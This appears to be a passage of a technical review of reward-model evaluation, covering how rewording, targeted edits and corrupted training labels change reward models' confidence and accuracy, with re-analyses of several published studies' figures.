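The two audits got different results for at least one model. When Zang and colleagues added typing errors to the prompt only, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had no significant drop in confidence on chat pairs from either RM-Bench or RewardBench. In reWordBench, paraphrasing lowered its score by 15 points and random letter substitutions lowered it by 19. reWordBench changes the prompt and the answers together and includes safety pairs and harder chat pairs, which may partly explain the difference. Passing one audit is poor evidence that a model will pass another.

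Revel and colleagues found a milder effect in an earlier, smaller study. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model with 435 million parameters, which agreed with the human labels on 74% of pairs in the full dataset and 71% of pairs in a rewritten 1% sample. Sentiment was the only quality whose changes significantly predicted new errors. The odds that a correct ranking became wrong rose by about 13% if the chosen text became less positive and by about 12% if the rejected text became more positive.

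A sample of about 1,600 pairs has a margin of error of roughly two points, so a three-point fall is probably real but small. The model was also trained on the original pairs, so some of the fall may come from the loss of familiar wording, which would not affect a test on new pairs.

### Whether confidence drops and accuracy changes carry different information

Zang and colleagues argue that confidence reveals weaknesses that accuracy does not. For each edit and subject, they correlated the models' effect sizes with their changes in accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.67, and many were close to zero, so they conclude that the two measures "capture different signals".

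The accuracy results behind this comparison appear to have columns in the wrong order. For the DPO model SOLAR, they show a change of 51 points when the prompt gains quotation marks and 2 points when the answers become longer. Yet SOLAR's confidence barely changed with the quotation marks (an effect size of 0.047) and fell sharply with the longer answers (0.774). Swapping the five prompt columns with the five answer columns puts SOLAR's accuracy losses for the answer edits in the same order as its effect sizes. The numbers labelled "improvements" must also be losses, since otherwise SOLAR's accuracy would have improved most where its confidence fell most.

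Recalculating the correlations for the chat pairs with the columns matched in this way gives a different picture.

| Edit to answers | Published correlation | Correlation with columns re-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Markdown | −0.24 | 0.34 |
| Synonyms | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Translation | −0.16 | 0.55 |
| Translation, expansion and Markdown | −0.07 | 0.61 |

All five are now positive. The same correction raises the correlation for expansion from 0.21 to 0.76 on safety pairs where refusing is better. For translation, the printed columns reproduce the published figure of −0.164 exactly, so the mix-up probably affected the analysis as well as the printed results.

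Models that lose more confidence therefore tend to lose more accuracy, although the relationship is loose. Llama3-8B-IDRM is the clearest exception. Translation lowered its confidence (an effect size of 0.525), but its accuracy rose by 17 points in the re-matched results. Both could be true if confidence fell in many pairs without changing their ranking, while a smaller number of wrong rankings became right. The results could also contain another error.

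Noise would weaken the correlations even if both measures reflected the same underlying weakness. Suppose an edit flips 20% of 129 rankings, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The true change in accuracy is zero, but the measured change has a standard error of about four percentage points. With the columns re-matched, most edits to prompts changed accuracy by less than five points, so how the models rank on those edits may be largely random.

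There is a standard formula for how much noise weakens a correlation:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_D R_A}.$$

Here $R_D$ and $R_A$ are the reliabilities of the confidence and accuracy measures, meaning the share of the variation between models that would recur with new pairs. If $R_D$ were 0.6 and $R_A$ were 0.5, two measures with a true correlation of 1 would have an observed correlation of about 0.55, the re-matched figure for translation. Zang and colleagues don't report reliabilities but could estimate them by splitting the pairs in half and checking whether the same models do badly in both halves.

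They also tested whether the change in accuracy separates models with a significant confidence drop from those without one. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group has a larger accuracy loss than one from the second. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The reported values range from 0.152 to 1.000, but they were calculated from the same misplaced columns, and some of the groups are tiny. The 1.000, for synonyms in code, depends on a single model with a significant confidence drop. For several other edits to mathematics and code, no model had a significant drop, so the AUROC is undefined, although the published value is 0.500.

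Confidence is still worth measuring because a pair can lose most of its margin without its ranking flipping. Wu and colleagues found that some edits hardly affected accuracy but greatly changed the raw scores. This only suggests that confidence changed too, because a shift shared by both answers leaves it unchanged. The audits so far don't show that confidence drops identify different weak models than accuracy losses do.

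### Newer models and the 2026 studies

Newer reward models are not clearly steadier than older ones. The audit by Zang and colleagues includes three successive Skywork reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. On chat pairs, their effect sizes for synonyms were 0.381, 0.435 and 0.449, from oldest to newest. The two older models had no significant drops in mathematics or code, whereas the newest had five in mathematics and four in code. These results cover only one family, but they are evidence against assuming that progress on benchmarks has solved the problem.

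*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that changes in wording still reverse preferences, but its edits are targeted at the model being tested. The method finds the words in each answer that most influence the score, uses GPT-4o to rephrase only those words, and repeats this until the preference flips. A flip shows that such a paraphrase exists for that pair, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary paraphrase would reverse the preference.

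The printed example also changes the tone. A user says that drinking makes them feel better, and the chosen answer opens by gently observing that alcohol seems to be a way to calm down. The paraphrase opens with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". Some people might well like that answer less, so a lower score isn't clearly a mistake. A second example is more convincing. It adds a warning to a correct answer about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, and a sentence calling the wrong answer helpful and safe. These additions flip the preference without changing the facts.

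*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found much more stability in two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution rather than choosing between two finished answers. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed the reward by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The paper suggests that these models have largely overcome the biases towards length and style that earlier research found in models that score whole answers. They were less reliable at detecting errors in reasoning, so their stability does not show that they judge solutions well.

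This fits the small drops on RM-Bench mathematics, but a change in one solution's reward differs from a change in confidence between two answers. Neither 2026 study repeats the older edits on a broad set of new general-purpose reward models. The finding that ordinary rewording can change a reward model's preferences remains credible, but the sizes of the drops were measured on models from 2025 and earlier.

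## Edits that ought to change the confidence

A reward model that gave every answer a score of 0 would pass all the tests of steady confidence described so far, because its confidence would be 0.5 before and after every edit. But it would be useless. Best-of-N sampling would pick an answer at random, and in RLHF every answer would have an advantage of zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the scores.

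Measures built only from surface edits can't detect this. *DynaCF* (2026), for example, rewrites the chosen answer's formatting, length or tone, then records how far the margin moves and whether the chosen answer now scores below the rejected one. The constant model gets zero on both measures, which is the best possible score.

Nearly constant reward models have a similar problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to the answers a policy tends to write. If $V$ is the average variance of those scores, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, even if the model ranks every pair correctly.

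Ranking-preserving edits only test whether confidence stays steady when it should, so testing whether it changes when it should requires edits that make an answer better or worse.

### Changing one quality

In the egg pair, confidence in the chosen answer starts at 0.77. If an edit makes the chosen answer vague ("boil it for a while"), confidence should fall. If the same edit makes the rejected answer vague instead, confidence should rise. If an edit changes the chosen answer to recommend microwaving the egg in its shell, which can make the egg explode, confidence should fall below 0.5, provided the rejected answer is merely dull.

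Whether an edit should raise or lower the model's confidence is usually obvious, but the right size of the change depends on how much the edit changes people's preferences. If the share who prefer the chosen answer falls from 80% to 55%, confidence should fall by about 0.25. A drop of 0.05 would look good in a stability audit, but it would reflect only a fifth of the change in preferences.

The edit should also leave other qualities alone, which is difficult because a vaguer answer may be longer or shorter. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) deals with this by instructing a language model to touch on many aspects of the topic without going into detail, then to make that vague version concrete again by explaining one aspect in depth at roughly the same length. Comparing these two versions keeps length nearly constant, and the editing model has rewritten both, as in the double rewrites by Reber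 and colleagues.

Another safeguard is a sham edit, which rewrites the same passage in a similar style without damaging it. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses sham edits to test a language-model judge of research proposals. The judge compares each original proposal with a subtly damaged version and, separately, with a sham version. The sham-adjusted preference is

$$P(\text{original wins} \mid \text{damaged}) - P(\text{original wins} \mid \text{sham}).$$

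An experimenter can subtract the drop in confidence after a neutral rewrite from the drop after a harmful one. If the harmful rewrite lowers confidence by 0.30 and the neutral one lowers it by 0.25, only 0.05 of the drop is due to the damage.

Both drops should still be reported alongside their difference. Drops of 0.05 and zero also differ by 0.05, but a model with those drops is much steadier. In *What Proves You Wrong*, the judge declared a tie in all 40 sham comparisons for each of three kinds of damage. It was perfectly stable on those comparisons, but a judge that always declared a tie would have been too.

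### An early test: contrast instructions

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests responsiveness by changing the prompt rather than the answers. It uses pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Swapping the prompts should reverse the reward model's preference between the two answers. A model that ignores the prompt would keep the same preference and be right half the time.

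The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing. Given a prompt, the models scored the matching answer higher in 53.6% of cases on average, compared with 82.8% for three of the researchers, who voted on 100 examples. The models' figure for summarization was 47.7%, even though the two articles in the printed example are about different people.

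A second test kept the answer fixed and checked whether it scored higher with its own prompt than with the other one. Accuracy was 49.4% for the models and 81.7% for people. This result is weaker evidence of a fault, because Bradley-Terry training never compares scores across prompts.

Training on answers with some words replaced by synonyms, and averaging each score with those of similar training examples, raised the two figures to 57.3% and 54.1%. The models were small by current standards, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the test would work on any reward model.

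### Contrastive explanations

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) edit the answers instead, to work out which qualities a reward model's preferences depend on. They start with two answers to the same prompt and call the one the model scores higher the "chosen" answer, whichever one people preferred. This report calls it the favoured answer to avoid confusion with human labels.

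The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out the words in each answer that relate to each of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and correctness.
2. It rewrites the favoured answer 15 times, making it worse on one attribute each time, and rewrites the other answer 15 times to make it better. The changes centre on the words from the first step.
3. The reward model scores each rewrite against the *original* version of the opposing answer. If the preference flips, the rewrite is a counterfactual. If it doesn't, the rewrite is a semifactual.
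4. For each attribute, the researchers calculate the share of comparisons in which the rewrite caused a flip. These shares form the model's sensitivity profile, with separate figures for favoured answers and the others.

In their example, a user asks how to pass a molecular chemistry exam. The preferred answer is "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend." The other is "Sounds tricky... maybe read a book?" The example doesn't include scores, so we assume 3.0 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the other.

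| Version of the favoured answer | Score | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.92 | |
| Less helpful: "Revise some things and practise with a friend." | 1.5 | 0.73 | Semifactual |
| More harmful: "Revise bonding types and copy from a friend." | −0.5 | 0.27 | Counterfactual |

Both edits lower confidence, but only the advice to cheat flips the preference, so this pair would count towards the model's sensitivity to harmlessness but not to helpfulness. If the other answer had scored 2.0 instead of 0.5, the vague version would have caused a flip too. The profile therefore depends on how far apart the answers' scores were before the edit, as well as on how strongly the model responds to it.

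A low flip rate can also result from weak editing. GPT-4o is instructed to make the favoured answer worse than its rival, but an answer rewritten as vague revision advice is arguably still better than "maybe read a book", so the reward model would be right not to flip. Without human judgements of the rewritten pairs, we can't tell whether a low rate comes from an unresponsive reward model or from weak edits.

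Some evidence suggests that the profiles reflect real differences between models. Jiang and colleagues compared three small reward models on a dataset of conversations about harmful requests. Only one had been trained on that dataset, and its preferences flipped most often when rewrites made the favoured answer worse on harmlessness and related attributes. Its ranking of the attributes was almost unrelated to the other two models' rankings, which resembled each other.

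The method also revealed score changes in the wrong direction. When a rewrite made a favoured answer ruder to the user, the same model's score went up. The method classifies such rewrites as semifactuals, along with those that correctly lowered the score but not enough to flip the preference. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. The signed confidence drop would distinguish the two cases.

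A follow-up test took 110 answers of the "What do you mean?" type and added "the hell" to each. The rude version scored higher than the original 75% of the time with one of the small models, and 51% and 56% of the time with the other two, which is no better than chance. With Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, it scored higher only 15% of the time. That model lost more than 20 points of accuracy in reWordBench when mathematical answers swapped formats, so a model can respond fairly well to rudeness and still be unstable under changes of format.

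### RewardExplainer

Fixed attributes such as "clarity" are broad, and each new comparison needs another 30 rewrites. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model, the explainer, to read two scored answers and describe in free-form text why the reward model scored one higher.

The explainer first learns from descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then produces several candidate descriptions for each pair. An editing model tests each candidate by adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Candidates that pass both tests become the preferred examples for a round of DPO training, and an equal number of failed candidates become the rejected examples.

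For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", one hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that put a direct answer before any background. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.297 to 3.031. Moving the direct answer to the end of the stronger response lowered its score from 7.062 to 5.750. Confidence in the stronger response began at 0.999 and fell only to 0.983 with the first edit and 0.996 with the second. Neither edit flipped the preference, so the contrastive method would have classed both as semifactuals. The individual scores are more informative here because the confidence was saturated and barely changed.

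The weaker answer had also suggested that cattle have wings, so a clear "no" made it more accurate as well as more direct. In another example, the editor added a clarifying question about waves but also deleted an irrelevant one about the moon. Either change could have caused the rise in score.

DPO training improved a 4-billion-parameter explainer, raising the share of its descriptions that passed both tests from 32% to 48% on 300 new pairs scored by FsfairX. The share was 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for attributes chosen from the list by Jiang and colleagues. Across three reward models and three explainers, 38% to 48% of descriptions passed both tests after training, so more than half still failed at least one.

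He and colleagues also used the descriptions to improve the reward models. They identified superficial habits that raised scores, such as padding and needlessly polished wording, and added them to the rejected answers while leaving the chosen answers unchanged. Further training on these pairs teaches a model to keep preferring the better answer. Srivastava and colleagues pursue both goals at once. They combine pairs that differ in one real quality with pairs labelled as ties because the difference is irrelevant to the question.

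The table shows each reward model's accuracy (%) before extra training, after training on ordinary extra pairs, and after training on the same number of targeted pairs.

| Reward model | Resisting reward hacking | Resisting judging biases | General judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
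| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

Training on targeted pairs gave the best results on both tests of resistance, with little change in general judging. But ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on the reward-hacking test. The benefit of targeting is clearer on the test of judging biases, at least for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, though the newer Skywork model gained little from either kind of training.

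### Process reward models

The two process reward models in *Reward Under Attack*, which hardly reacted to rephrasing, also scored solutions that no longer matched the question or contained faulty reasoning. Such faults should lower the reward sharply. These are the average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
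| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Detection varied even within one kind of fault. Qwen's reward fell by almost the full amount for many solutions with an added assumption, but barely moved for others. Some of these small changes may be defensible, because an assumption that the calculation doesn't use doesn't make the result wrong.

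The paper reports conflicting results for unrelated questions. Its text and plots show Skywork's reward typically falling by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely changing, which is hard to reconcile with the averages above. The results therefore don't show which model is better at detecting a mismatched question.

### Measuring stability and responsiveness together

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define two separate measures. Discriminative ability is how often a better answer outscores a worse one by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Specificity is how often two equally good answers score within $\varepsilon$ of each other. A model that gives every answer the same score has 0% discriminative ability and 100% specificity.

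Their example prompt is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One Skywork model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Both answers are correct, yet the margin of 18 implies near certainty that Djokovic is the better answer. Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

On a benchmark of such questions, four reward models had discriminative abilities of 93% to 99% but specificities of only 35% to 45%. The specificities may be slightly too low, because the calculation treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad. The benchmark also tests stability more broadly than rewording does, since the answers differ in content.

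A larger tolerance improves specificity at the expense of discriminative ability. Suppose that neighbouring levels of quality are one point apart and that irrelevant features shift each score by up to half a point either way, with every shift equally likely. Then Viswanathan and colleagues show that

$$\text{discriminative ability} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon).$$

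With a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% and specificity is 19%. A tolerance of two thirds gives the highest possible average of the two, with discriminative ability at 78% and specificity at 89%. Grouping similar scores into levels can do better in theory, but in practice it also involved a trade-off. For one model, it raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%.

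An experimenter can measure both properties by making two edited versions of each preference pair, one with a neutral rewrite and one with a harmful edit that makes the chosen answer worse than the rejected one. The table shows invented confidences for the original pair, the neutral rewrite and the harmful edit, in that order. Averaging scores over several rewordings might make a model in the bottom left cell more stable, but it can't help a model whose scores don't reflect the quality in question.

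| | Responsive to real differences | Unresponsive to real differences |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable under neutral edits** | 0.85, 0.84, 0.30. Confidence changes only when the answer gets worse. | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50. The constant model is the extreme case. |
| **Unstable under neutral edits** | 0.85, 0.60, 0.30. The model notices the damage but also reacts to wording. | 0.85, 0.60, 0.82. The model reacts to wording and misses the damage. |

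## Corrupting training labels and retraining

To measure how much a reward model depends on its training labels, an experimenter swaps a random share of them, retrains, and compares the new model with a clean one on the same untouched test pairs. The share of swapped labels is the label corruption rate, $e$.

### What random swaps should do

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$. After random swapping, a label favours A in two cases: the annotator chose A and the label stayed as it was, or the annotator chose B and the experimenter swapped the label. The share of labels favouring A is therefore

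$$p_e = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this share. With enough data and a flexible enough model, confidence should therefore move from $p$ to $p_e$.

| Confidence with clean labels | 10% swapped | 30% swapped | 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
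| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

When a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, every confidence keeps the same fraction, $1-2e$, of its distance from 0.5. The ranking therefore stays the same until half the labels are wrong, and reverses beyond that point. A confidence of $p$ in the clean model drops by $e(2p-1)$, so the drop is largest for the pairs where the clean model's confidence was highest.

For close pairs, corruption also multiplies the margin by about $1-2e$, so the margin halves when 25% of the labels are wrong. Large margins shrink faster, because the best-fitting confidence cannot exceed $1-e$. For example, a pair with a confidence of 0.95 under clean labels has a margin of 2.94, which halves when about 15% of the labels are wrong.

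Real training sets are limited, so rankings get worse well before 50% of labels are flipped. If a fraction $e$ of labels is flipped, the signal in close pairs shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, while the random variation in the labels stays about the same. To rank such pairs as reliably as before, a developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many of them: 1.6 times as many at 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Methods designed for bad labels also get worse. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the relative error of the paper's own noise-resistant method rose from 0.285 with 20% of labels flipped to 0.612 with 40%.

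The formula also treats each pair separately, whereas a reward model gives each answer a single score. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, both with a probability of 0.95. If 10% of labels are swapped, the formula lowers both probabilities to 0.86. Scores that produce those two values imply that A beats C with a probability of 0.97, but the formula gives 0.90. No set of scores can match all three probabilities, so the table is only an approximate guide.

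### Confidence falls towards 0.5

As Shen and colleagues swapped more preference labels, their reward models' confidences clustered around 0.5, across model sizes and datasets. They conclude that label noise makes predictions less certain rather than reversing them.

For models trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, calibration error fell from 0.183 with clean labels to 0.086 with 30% of the labels swapped. The model trained on clean labels must have been overconfident, and the swaps happened to correct some of that. If it had been calibrated, the same swaps would have made it underconfident.

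Shen and colleagues also write that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, but in their results, models kept only 78.9% to 95.4% of their accuracy with 30% flipped. These percentages look high partly because guessing is right half the time. A model that starts at 70% accuracy would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing. The lowest figure was for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. If that model had started at 70%, it would have fallen to 55%, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

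### The *Aligning to Illusions* experiment

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026; not the Wu of reWordBench) is the most detailed study of this kind. It first examined whether human labels are reliable. Fifty participants chose between pairs of answers, and in 200 trials the next page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading stating that they had selected it. They didn't notice in 91% of these trials. This suggests that many preferences are weakly held, but it doesn't measure how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

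Wu then trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels swapped, and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs. One model was DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, trained five times at each rate with different random seeds. The other was Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion parameters, trained three times at each rate. These are the results for DeBERTa:

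| Labels swapped | Accuracy loss (points) | Paired effect size | Rankings that differ from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.42 | not stated |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.44 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.45 | 44% |

The mean margin fell much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted an S-shaped curve to the margins and estimated that they halve when 16.3% of labels are wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which is fair when 10% of labels are wrong but not at 30%. DeBERTa was about 66% accurate when trained on uncorrupted labels, so a loss of 4.5 points removes more than a quarter of its 16-point advantage over guessing.

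DeBERTa's 16.3% fits the derivation, but Gemma's 32.6% doesn't. If the clean model is calibrated, the mean margin should halve by the time 25% of labels are wrong. Gemma may not have been calibrated, or the curve may be inaccurate. Wu trained no models with between 30% and 50% of labels wrong, the range containing Gemma's estimate, and the curve never reaches zero, although the margins should be zero at 50%.

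Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, which also differ in architecture and training settings. Results from Shen and colleagues on the same dataset suggest otherwise. With 30% of labels swapped, their 7-billion-parameter Llama2 base model kept 78.9% of its accuracy, while models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters kept 88.6% and 90.1%.

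To test whether corrupted labels affect which answers a reward model picks, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had the clean and corrupted models each pick the best one, and scored the picks with the clean model. Selecting with the clean model raised the score by 0.335, while selecting with the 50% model raised it by almost nothing. These scores measure agreement with the clean model rather than quality as people see it. Wu also warns that even the 50% model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, which gives an illusion of progress. This happens with any scorer, including a random one, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

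### What the effect size measures

Wu doesn't specify whether the paired effect size describes changes in margins or in probabilities. Margins are the only continuous per-pair measure in the methods description, so the effect size almost certainly describes them. It isn't directly comparable to the effect sizes that Zang and colleagues calculated from confidence drops.

Wu calls the effect size of 0.36 at 10% corruption medium and contrasts it with the tiny loss of accuracy. But if every margin shrinks by the same proportion, the effect size is the same whether that proportion is 1% or 100%. This holds exactly for confidence drops, because each drop in the derivation is $e(2p-1)$ and $e$ cancels when we divide the mean by the standard deviation.

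This explains why the effect size hardly rises between 20% and 50% corruption, even though the model goes from useful to worthless. At 50%, the new margins are close to zero, so each pair's margin changes by nearly its full clean value. The effect size of 0.447 is then the mean of the clean margins divided by their standard deviation. If those margins follow a normal distribution, 67% of them are positive, which is close to the clean model's accuracy.

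The mean margin and the mean confidence drop are therefore better measures of how much damage the corruption did. The effect size at 10% is probably lower because random differences between training runs are large compared with a small systematic change.

### What a model learns from pure noise

When half the labels are swapped, they no longer indicate which answer is better. Wu reports that a model trained on these labels still tended to score longer answers higher, and that the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 in the model trained on clean labels to 0.39 in this one.

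The two numbers aren't comparable because the first is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 at 30% corruption and fell back to 0.15 at 50%. A Spearman correlation of 0.39 is moderate. Length accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranks, so Wu's phrase "ordered by length" is too strong.

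Still, a model trained on noise doesn't score answers at random. The swapped labels contain no information about length, so the preference for long answers presumably comes from the pretrained model or the training setup. The clean model also slightly favoured long answers, which may explain why the 50% model disagreed with it on 44% of pairs rather than 50%.

### Swapping easy or hard pairs

Wu also swapped the labels of a chosen 30% of pairs, either those with the largest margins ("easy" pairs) or those with the smallest ("hard" pairs). Swapping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma, and changed DeBERTa's ranking of 40% of the test pairs. Swapping the easy pairs changed its ranking of 23%, not much more than random swapping did.

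This is surprising because the loss function suggests the opposite. The factor $1-\sigma(m)$, which sets the strength of the correction, is only 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair with a confidence of 0.95. Swapping the label raises it to 0.95, compared with about 0.5 for a close pair. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most of the learning signal. That is true when the labels are correct, but a wrong label produces a stronger correction on an easy pair than on a close one.

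If "lowest margin" instead means most negative, the hard pairs are those where a clean model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Swapping these labels should help. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made the reward model worse, and that flipping their labels before retraining improved its performance on validation data.

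Neither meaning fits Wu's result, and the paper doesn't specify which model supplied the margins. The two conditions may have been mixed up, so the claim that errors on hard pairs do the most damage needs to be replicated independently.

### Noise in graded labels

Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted a different kind of label, the seven preference levels (−3 to 3) in HelpSteer2 that their reward model learns from. "Random" noise replaced a label with any of the seven levels with equal probability. "Shift" noise moved it up or down one level. The table shows average accuracy (%) on two benchmarks.

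| Labels corrupted | Random noise, RewardBench | Random noise, RM-Bench | Shift noise, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 80.4 | 65.5 | 82.8 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 59.7 | 80.8 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 45.2 | 84.6 |

Randomly replacing a label does about half as much harm as swapping it, so these rates are less severe than they look next to Wu's. Three of the seven levels favour the originally preferred answer, so many replaced labels keep the original preference. With 25% corruption, only about 11% of labels are reversed and about 4% become ties. Replacing 25% of labels leaves as much signal as swapping 12.5%, and replacing all of them leaves as much as swapping half.

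Shift noise is milder still, because moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. It isn't surprising, then, that the rankings hold up.

With 25% random noise, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but was 3.9 points lower on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance matches the baseline. It is hard to tell whether this drop is real or chance variation between training runs, because the results have no error bars and some are odd. Oddly, shifting every label gave a RewardBench score 3.8 points higher than shifting three quarters of them, and slightly higher than using clean labels.

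The experiment also didn't include an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same corrupted labels, so it doesn't show whether graded training makes a model more tolerant of noise.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Random swapping is convenient, but real annotators don't make mistakes at random. For example, they may misjudge long answers more often than short ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as above but gives each pair its own swap probability. A pair's ranking then reverses if its swap probability exceeds 0.5, even if the average across the dataset is only 10%.

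To simulate this, they built a small model that assigned each training pair a flip probability based on features of its answers, and flipped every label whose probability exceeded a threshold. They then trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, with DPO and measured the accuracy (%) of its implicit reward on clean test pairs.

| Labels swapped | UltraFeedback | HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|
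| 0% | 68.2 | 98.9 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 93.5 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 83.5 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 73.3 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 58.6 |

In HH_Golden, the chosen answers are much better than the rejected ones, so a model trained on clean labels makes almost no mistakes. Accuracy fell by about one point for every 1% of labels swapped. We would expect this drop if the model learned the reversed preference for the affected kind of pair and got those pairs wrong in the test too. If the swaps had been random, the remaining correct labels on similar pairs would have outweighed the wrong ones.

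Xu and colleagues didn't include random swaps as a control. For a rough comparison, their model kept 81% of its accuracy on UltraFeedback with 30% of labels swapped, while Shen and colleagues' scalar models kept 93% to 95% on the same dataset with random swaps.

Methods that correct for random noise can also fail when errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with flips that depend on answer length. Once length-dependent flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a method that models noise explicitly, became less accurate than ordinary DPO.

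Errors that fall mostly on close pairs should have a much smaller effect. A 30% annotator error rate on a pair with a probability of 0.55 lowers its best-fitting confidence only to 0.52, and a 2% error rate on a pair with a probability of 0.95 lowers it to 0.93.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, many labels on close pairs go against the better answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from this model, and 33.6% of them disagreed with the true order of the answers. The trend the paper studies still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that more data is needed for the noise to average out. Drawing labels this way is far less harmful than swapping 33.6% of them at random, because the drawn labels have exactly the frequencies that the reward model is trained to learn.

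In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) corrupted labels that record which of two *preferences* is stronger. They flipped these labels most often when the two preferences were similar in strength, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly as they increased the noise. This result is less informative than it seems, because the labels for which answer is better remained intact throughout. When they made the strength labels completely random, one version of their method had a lower win rate against another model and its margins tracked the strength of preferences less closely, but its accuracy rose slightly and so did not reveal that the strength labels had become useless.

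Making clear pairs ambiguous removes information, unlike mislabelling pairs that were already close. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation with known true rewards. They took between 10% and 80% of the training pairs and redrew their preference probabilities from between 0.4 and 0.6. As they changed more pairs, following the model's choices lost more true reward, and the loss varied more between runs. Labels on the changed pairs are nearly coin flips, so changing 80% of pairs leaves about as much signal as swapping the labels on 40%.

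### Why clean models need retraining too

Wu's DeBERTa models trained with 10% of labels swapped ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from those trained on clean labels, even though the derivation implies that random swaps below 50% shouldn't change any ranking. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

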